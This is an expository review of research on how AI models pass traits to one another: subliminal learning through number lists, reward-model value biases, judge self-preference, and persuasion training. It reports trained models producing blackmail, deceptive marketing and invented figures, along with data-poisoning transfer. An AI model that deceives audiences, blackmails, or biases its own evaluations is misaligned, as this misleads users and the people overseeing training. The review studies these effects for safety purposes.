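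A student from another base model has a different Jacobian, K. The part of its first step that comes from the trait is proportional to KᵀJd. The inner product of that part with d is proportional to (Kd) · (Jd), which can have either sign. If K = (−1, 2) in the example, this product is −1. The theorem, which assumes a shared start, neither guarantees transfer to such a student nor rules it out.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any digit images or on the outputs that represent digits. The owl experiment fits the theorem less well, because its teacher had a system prompt but unchanged parameters.

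### What carries the signal

Zur and colleagues proposed that particular numbers carry the signal. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, but the internal vector from which it predicts the next token has only thousands of dimensions. Some tokens, which Zur and colleagues call entangled, therefore have to share directions, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the others. In their example, a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often, the student learns to do the same, and "owl" becomes more probable as a side effect.

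Telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1 to 90 percent, without any training. For most animals, the entangled numbers, whose probability rises with that of the animal's name, also appeared more often in data from the teacher that preferred that animal. When the teacher could only use tokens with a probability above 5 percent, the success rate for transferring a preference for owls fell from 60 to about 28 percent, so improbable tokens explain only part of the effect.

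But entanglement doesn't seem necessary, because Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference from data without entangled tokens. They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, two teachers may agree on every comma but disagree on the digit after "412, 5". The key evidence, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is that the preference no longer transferred when training ignored these positions. This doesn't explain how learning a digit changes a preference for animals.

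Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The team took the average shift in activations caused by a system prompt such as "You love cats." as the teacher's steering vector. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they instead added the vector and left out the prompt, training on the numbers still passed on the preference.

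Fine-tuning then shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Resetting the activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference. The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. In Qwen, the effect of steering the original model correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after training, across 16 animals. Preferences for the four animals for which steering had no effect did not transfer.

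On this account, the vector has a meaningful effect on answers about animals, but its effect on numbers is arbitrary and depends on the details of one model's weights. A student with the same weights can reproduce the effect on numbers by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that the link between the vector and the numbers is arbitrary. It reports that adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared made transfer considerably stronger.

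The account may also help explain why experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy data. In this model, an error that is barely noticeable in a single training step can dominate the final result.

Number frequencies are the simplest candidate for what carries the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested them in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's completions. They then took the unmodified model's completions and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small model that has only been pretrained, students trained on these artificial lists still showed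 40 to 92 percent of the transfer that the teacher's own lists produced.

A shift in frequencies can be hard to see. If a teacher writes a number 20 percent more often than usual, that number might appear 36 times in a dataset instead of 30, which is within chance variation. But hundreds of numbers can each shift a little, and training responds to all of them at once.

Frequencies matter less in other models. Tang and colleagues retained only 5 to 36 percent of the transfer in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. Earlier teams working with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses. This preserved the frequencies but destroyed the order, and transfer fell sharply. Part of the signal in those models must therefore depend on how the numbers relate to each other or to the prompt.

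These explanations are partly compatible, because divergence tokens and number frequencies describe the data, while a steering vector describes what changes inside the student. The steering-vector account has the best causal evidence because Blank and colleagues intervened on both the teacher and the student, but they acknowledge that the steering vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

### How far the acquired preference reaches

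Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many parameters this addition has. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the rate was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. Neither team found any transfer when training changed all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found none when they used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each parameter separately.

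These limits aren't universal. Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. But whether subliminal learning occurs in a particular model can depend heavily on the training method.

The student's preference can also depend on the system prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers was given Qwen's default system prompt, which it had also seen during training. With an empty system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the trained addition only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the default prompt. Because the preference depends so heavily on one line of the prompt, it is weak evidence even by the standard of stated preferences, and falls well short of showing a behavioural disposition.

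Students can also acquire a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured this with a matrix of 30 teacher traits by 30 possible answers. The entry for teacher trait z and answer z′ is

SL(z, z′) = average of log(probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before training)

where the average is over several questions. Suppose the teacher's favourite colour is emerald. If training raises the student's probability of answering "emerald" from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, that entry is log 2, or 0.69. If it also raises "green" from 5 to 15 percent, the entry for green is log 3, or 1.10, and green has gained more than the teacher's own trait.

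The study found this pattern for emerald and many other colours, cities and animals, with data that included numbers, chemical symbols, mathematics solutions and code. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 508 of them a closely related answer did. A developer who tests a shopping assistant only for Brand A could therefore miss a new preference for similar brands.

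The matrix provides another test of what carries the signal. Across twelve settings, the researchers correlated it with three measures. Correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 for the effect of adding the teacher's steering vector to the student, from 0.28 to 0.72 for similarity in how two teachers shifted their outputs, and from only −0.13 to 0.44 for a measure based on entangled tokens. All of these results concern stated preferences, since the researchers measured answers to direct questions.

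Experiments with images test whether an acquired preference extends beyond such questions. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained one teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal and a control teacher to choose that animal exactly half the time. Both teachers then received images of coloured shapes and generated numbers from a range that depended on the number of shapes. The researchers kept only images for which both teachers gave valid answers, so the training data for the two teachers' students differed only in the numbers. When choosing among six animal pictures, students of the biased teacher picked its preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did. Preferences for facial features such as beards also transferred in some cases.

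The students' explanations of their choices also shared more words and phrases with the biased teacher's explanations, even when all the models had chosen the same picture, so more had changed than the students' choices. However, picking a picture on request is still close to stating a preference.

Amjith and colleagues tested transfer to a task less like the training task. They trained students on numbers, then used them to encode text prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles had no such effect. This shows that the animal preference affects how the student represents language in general. It isn't clearly a behavioural disposition, because the student only encoded the prompts and a separate model drew the pictures.

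### When teacher and student share less

In the theorem, "initialisation" means the weights from which the teacher and student both start fine-tuning, which for a language model are the result of pretraining. Elsewhere in this debate, it can mean the random weights a model has before pretraining. The theorem doesn't cover two models that begin with the same random weights but have different weights after pretraining, which can happen, for example, if they saw the data in a different order.

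Tang and colleagues tested this by varying the random initial weights, the order of the pretraining data, the data themselves, the model size and the architecture. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists. They measured how the probability of that animal changed relative to a matched control student trained on the unmodified model's numbers.

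Many of the effects were small, so the researchers counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. In every condition, far more students passed this test than would be expected if the teacher's trait made no difference. Among Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 students passed, whereas chance alone would produce more than 586 only 5 percent of the time.

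| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
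| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians include only the students that passed the test, which makes the weaker conditions look better than they are. For the same Pythia model, this excludes 3 percent of students, so 35.3 points is close to the typical result. When both initial weights and data order differed, it excludes 81 percent, and the typical student didn't beat the best control. The real difference between these conditions is therefore larger than the gap between 35.3 and 0.8. A few students in the weak conditions gained a lot, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language modeling ability.

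Sharing the random initial weights mattered in Pythia, where the median was 6.0 points with the same initial weights and 1.9 with different ones. It had no clear advantage in OLMo, where models with different initial weights but the same data did slightly better. Using exactly the same pretrained model mattered most in both families.

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model that loved cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

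In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the trait was the ability to count the letters in words. A Qwen student trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions reached 59.8 percent accuracy, up from about 27 percent for the original model. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9 percent.

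A teacher's data that fail to transfer a trait to one model may still transfer it to another. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining. One version of Pythia-160M, from partway through pretraining, wrote numbers that had a larger effect on later versions of the model than on itself. As a student, it acquired little from any teacher.

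### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it wrote itself, so the teacher can influence it only through next-token probabilities. Tang and colleagues trained students to minimise the reverse KL divergence,

loss = average over positions of Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the same measure that keeps a model close to its reference model in reinforcement learning, with the teacher in place of the reference model. It is called "reverse" because it weights the differences by the student's probabilities and not the teacher's.

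Suppose the student has written "In the park we saw a" and gives "bear" a probability of 1 percent, while a teacher that loves bears gives it 5 percent. If the two models agree on the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens, the loss at this position is about 0.025. Even if the student then writes "dog" and the text never mentions a bear, training would still raise its probability of "bear", because the loss reaches zero only when all the probabilities match.

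The teachers in the main experiments had learned to favour an animal from synthetic documents, and the students continued ordinary documents. A filter removed any text that mentioned the animal or used related words. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs with different architectures. At the end of training, students from the same base model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. A few hundred distinct samples, each used several times, produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000.

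Although the text was unrelated to the trait, the teacher's probabilities could still give the student direct information about bears. To test this, the researchers used a variant that keeps only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, then left 43 tokens for animal names out of the loss. Transfer within the same model dropped sharply but didn't disappear. Transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared, so for that pair it was mostly ordinary learning from visible probabilities, which filtering the text can't remove.

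The strength of a teacher's preference also didn't reliably predict how much of it the teacher would pass on. Teachers that had learned about bears from first-person statements had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person statements, but passed on less of it. A developer who uses a specialist teacher at this stage therefore can't judge what it will pass on just by asking what it prefers. The experiments mostly used small pretrained models and measured only stated preferences, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in a trained assistant.

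### Ordinary text and the Gemini traits

Traits transfer more easily between model families when the training data are ordinary text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma 3 12B teacher with a positive attitude to a subject, such as New York City, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, generated responses, and filters removed explicit and implicit references to the subject. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the filtered responses still became more positive about it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), who study deliberate data poisoning, also found transfer across model families.

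One reader of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* objected to the title and suggested "subtle generalization", reserving "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models. The distinction is useful because text has many associations that a filter can miss. *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, the follow-up with open models, mentions London's association with rain and fish and chips. A student model from any family could learn something about attitudes to Britain from these associations. This explanation is much less plausible for numbers, and their effect on other models is correspondingly small. The study of attitudes, like the animal experiments, measured stated preferences.

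Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* treats the different initial weights of its teacher and student as evidence against subliminal learning. This difference makes a large effect less likely, particularly from only 10,000 responses, but it does not rule out subliminal learning. The experiments with Pythia and OLMo show that small effects can pass between models that share neither weights nor architecture.

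DeepMind also argues that its students matched their teachers only loosely, whereas one might expect subliminal learning to copy each trait directly. This is weaker evidence, because even between copies of the same model, subliminal learning can transfer one animal preference almost completely and another not at all. Traits related to the teacher's also often increase more than the teacher's trait itself.

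DeepMind's experiments with mixed data provide a better argument. Training on Gemini's responses to the date prompts was enough to produce doubt about the date, and training on its responses to the roleplay prompts was enough to produce blackmail. If the signal were unrelated to the content, it should have been spread across all of Gemini's responses, and those two small groups should have had no special effect. Most of the effect therefore more likely came from the content of the responses, though a small subliminal contribution remains possible.

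## Rewards given by another model

A student can also learn another model's preferences from that model's scores, without training on any text the other model wrote. A bias too small to notice in the scores can become a strong preference in the student, and the training objective determines how strong.

### From written principles to a reward

This kind of training needs tens of thousands of comparisons, which developers used to pay people to make. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model compare responses for harmlessness. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but their only input on harmlessness was a list of 16 short principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

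The method began with supervised fine-tuning. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers had it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, doing this four times in all. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, which brought it close to the intended behaviour before reinforcement learning began.

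In the next stage, which uses AI feedback, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A judge, usually a model that had only been pretrained, received the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the two letters, such as 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, and used them as the label.

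A reward model then learned from these labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, to give any single response a score. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

where r_a and r_b are the two scores. A label of 70 percent for A therefore asks for a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model.

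Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than earlier ones trained on harmlessness labels from people. The new assistants were also much less evasive. The earlier ones had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because the workers who labelled their training data had rewarded evasive answers. A rater's habits can therefore pass to the student, whether the rater is a person or a model.

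When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The AI judge had presumably rated such phrases slightly higher across many different conversations. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and so did drawing a different principle for each comparison.

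Confident labels caused another problem. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers got better results when they limited these labels to between 40 and 60 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula may explain this, since a 99 percent label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' scores, compared with only 0.4 for a 60 percent label.

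Anthropic still uses a descendant of this method. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which replaces the list of separate principles with long explanations of the behaviour the company wants and why. Claude uses the document to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions on all of these. One generation of Claude can therefore influence the next through both the text it writes and its rankings. The announcement gives no figures for how much of the training depends on either.

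Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but the next model learns from the current model's interpretation of it. If a judge applies the principle of picking the recommendation that serves the customer better, and two shoes are equally good, the principle doesn't determine which to pick, so any leaning the judge has towards Brand A decides the label.

### How a small bias grows

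How far such a leaning changes the student depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Written out for a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums are over all possible responses y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

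r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

The constant is the same for every response. Taking exponentials and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, we get

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. The trained policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well: any policy π falls short of the best possible value by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*).

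Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers a probability of 50 percent each. The judge adds 0.1 to the score of the first, perhaps because it names Brand A, and β is 0.05. The odds of the first answer over the second are multiplied by e^(0.1/0.05), which is e² or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 7.4/8.4, or about 88 percent. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters:

| β | Factor on the odds for a bonus of 0.1 | Probability of the favoured answer |
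|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |

The bias would be hard to find in the judge's labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means the judge picks the favoured answer in 52.5 percent of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons between equally good answers, the split would be about 525 to 475, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The bias can also outweigh a difference in quality. If the second answer should score 0.05 higher than the first, the first still scores 0.05 higher and ends up with 73 percent.

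The student's preferences change only when the judge scores some of the student's possible responses to a prompt higher than others. If the judge adds the same amount to every score, the addition cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Developers can't list every possible response, so they use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses and updates the model step by step, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. In the example, a student that stayed at 50 percent would score only about 0.02 points below the best value of the objective, so a student might never pick up the bias if training is short or noisy. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it has the same optimum if its assumptions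 about preferences hold.

Training can also overshoot the formula's prediction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network can't represent the exact optimum, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs. A student could then stop giving one of two answers that the judge scores equally, even though the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. The 88 percent is an indication of how strong the pressure is, and a real student's figure could be higher or lower.

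### Values a reward model inherits

Developers normally make a reward model by training a language model on comparisons. Even if people made every comparison, the original language model can still affect the reward model's scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed this by giving a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

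To test whether the pattern was general, the researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing than models built on Gemma did, and models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

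Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups, but by a wider margin in the Gemma group. On average, the Gemma group's top ten included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second set of word lists gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing in the world, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group also ranked the words higher when the question was about the worst thing. A model that valued authority more should rank it lower as the worst thing, so these three differences may reflect the words themselves more than the models' values.

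The researchers then looked for the difference in the models from which the reward models had started. Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, both after instruction training and after pretraining alone. The formula for the optimal policy provided another test. Rearranged, it gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

so for any two language models we can work out which reward would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama, weighting each token by its average probability in the two models so that words neither would ever use didn't dominate. Among more than 85,000 tokens, the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" also came out above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different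 sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size.

More preference data reduced the difference, but slowly. The researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the final difference was smaller with more data. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

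A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than one built on Gemma. This leaning was also harder to correct, and the gap with the Llama model remained after training on the largest set. Two reward models from another team also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved that model's leanings too.

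Someone who trains a Qwen assistant with a reward model built on Llama could therefore give the assistant a leaning from Llama, even if all the comparisons came from people. Christian and colleagues didn't train any assistants, so this is a prediction from the formula. Their main measure ranks words but doesn't show how far apart the scores are, which is needed for the formula. Assistants also seldom answer in one word, although the researchers cite earlier evidence of the same pattern in answers of up to nine tokens.

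### When judges favour their own kind

Some judges also give higher scores to their own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models judged their own and each other's answers. The researchers measured how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

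On the coding tests, this ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its large ratio applies to a small share of its verdicts. On instructions such as those about commas, almost all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

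A judge's taste can affect its scores more when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted a model's total score by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more susceptible to self-preference than those about accuracy. Yet the two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. *UDA* (2025) reports a similar spread on a general benchmark, where judges ranged from underrating their own answers by 38 percent to overrating them by 90 percent.

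Models that judge answers often favor those from other models in their family, as well as their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers ranked those from their own family higher than outside judges did, by about as much as they did for their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, found the same tendency in nine of twelve pairings of one Qwen-based model with another.

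Much of a judge model's apparent preference for its own answers may be ordinary confusion. A judge that can't solve a problem will often misjudge solutions to it, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this by taking questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, its votes don't depend on which model wrote the answer.

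On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average of 39 percent of the vote, but only 7 percentage points remained after the researchers subtracted the vote for the replacement answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of 44 points remained. On a reading test, Llama favoured its own wrong answers slightly less than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this method and attribute an average of about 90 percent of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half the results were no longer statistically significant.

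*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that strong models favoured their own answers largely because those answers were better. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly on questions where the judge itself did badly, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced it. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that such reasoning helped, and Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement from more reasoning on instruction-following.

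The self-preference that survives these controls doesn't seem to require a judge to know who wrote an answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the authors' names weakened the effect by about 8 percent, so hiding them does little to prevent it. The more likely cause is that judges give higher scores to familiar kinds of answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that the style of the text and the data from a judge's later training stages both influence the bias.

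A judge's bias towards responses like its own affects a student's training only if the student's possible responses differ in how much they resemble the judge's. If they all resemble the judge's equally, each gets the same bonus and it cancels out. But if a Llama student writes some answers that sound like Qwen and a Qwen judge scores those higher, reinforcement learning moves the student towards Qwen's style. A judge's confused verdicts also affect the student, because it learns from a high score whatever caused it. When a model scores its own outputs over many rounds, these errors can accumulate.

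Pombal and colleagues found considerably more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly, as in Constitutional AI, than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

### Rewards from a simulated audience

Models can also score outputs by role-playing the people the outputs are meant to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title is their term for competitive success at the expense of alignment.

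In the three tasks, the models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from biographies of American congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Training used 1,024 items per task, and testing used another 1,024.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each item, the model in training wrote two messages, and every character commented on both and chose one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the less popular message and fine-tuned the model on the other, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

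El and Zou then put the trained models up against the originals before the same kind of audience and had GPT-4o flag problems in their messages. Their best-known results are a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent increase in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3 percent" means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to the original model's rate, which was often very low:

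| Task, model and method | Contests won | Problem | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
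| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
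| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The well-known sales result combines two training methods. The 6.3 percent figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0 percent increase comes from text feedback. That 14.0 percent amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54 percent of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third run. The increase for Qwen on social media is much more reliable, with about 32 more flagged posts in 1,024 and almost the same result in every run.

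"Disinformation" here means only a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, and GPT-4o flagged any message that contained one. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, and the trained model wrote 80. A correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere would also count. People checked 20 messages for each type of problem and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but 20 messages are too few to show whether it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, which would matter when the rates are around 2 percent.

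The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2 percent of the time, very close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated the comparisons as independent, but they all came from 38 participants judging the same 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. The test also doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches.

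### A goal or a winning style

El and Zou see their results as evidence that competition for an audience erodes alignment. Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, but these increases were not consistently linked to winning more. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, although it won hardly any more customers. Llama gained popularity on social media while inventing fewer figures.

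El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models generally won at least as often as before. On average, misrepresentation in marketing rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent, much as with the first audience. But disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6 percent. After text feedback, Qwen's invented figures on social media increased by 77 percent, compared with 189 percent for the first audience. The tendencies towards populism and exaggerated marketing therefore look more general than the others, which seem to depend on the audience.

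This kind of increase doesn't require a goal. Suppose 2 percent of a model's posts contain an invented figure, and those posts win 60 percent of their contests. Invented figures then appear in 2.4 percent of the winning posts, because 2 × 0.6/0.5 = 2.4. A model that learns to write exactly like the winners would invent 20 percent more figures, even if it had no representation of the audience or of what persuades it. Most of the increases in sales and elections are about this size.

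Qwen's invented figures on social media are harder to explain this way. Each contest has two posts, so picking winners can at most double the share of posts with an invented figure, even if those posts always win. Qwen's share rose by a factor of 2.4 with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9 with text feedback. The model may have learned a more dramatic and specific style from the winning posts, which then led it to invent figures where the original model would have used none. Text feedback also trained it on comments written by GPT-4o-mini, and it could have picked up habits from them.

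Fine-tuning itself may also have made the models less careful. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but all the trained models had learned from the audience's choices. Comparing them with a control model trained on messages picked at random from each pair would show how much of the increase came from those choices.

The winning style may also reflect the audience's preferences more than its general persuasiveness. El and Zou acknowledge that simulated characters might favour messages that match the style of the model behind them, which would be another case of model judges preferring text like their own. The test with human participants makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation for Llama's sales pitches, but it didn't cover the other tasks or Qwen.

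None of this meets the standard for a pursued goal. The models ignored the instruction to stay faithful to the source, but they gave up no reward by doing so, because nothing in training penalised it. The results aren't clear evidence of a behavioural disposition either, because although the test items were new, the tasks and the type of audience were the same as in training.

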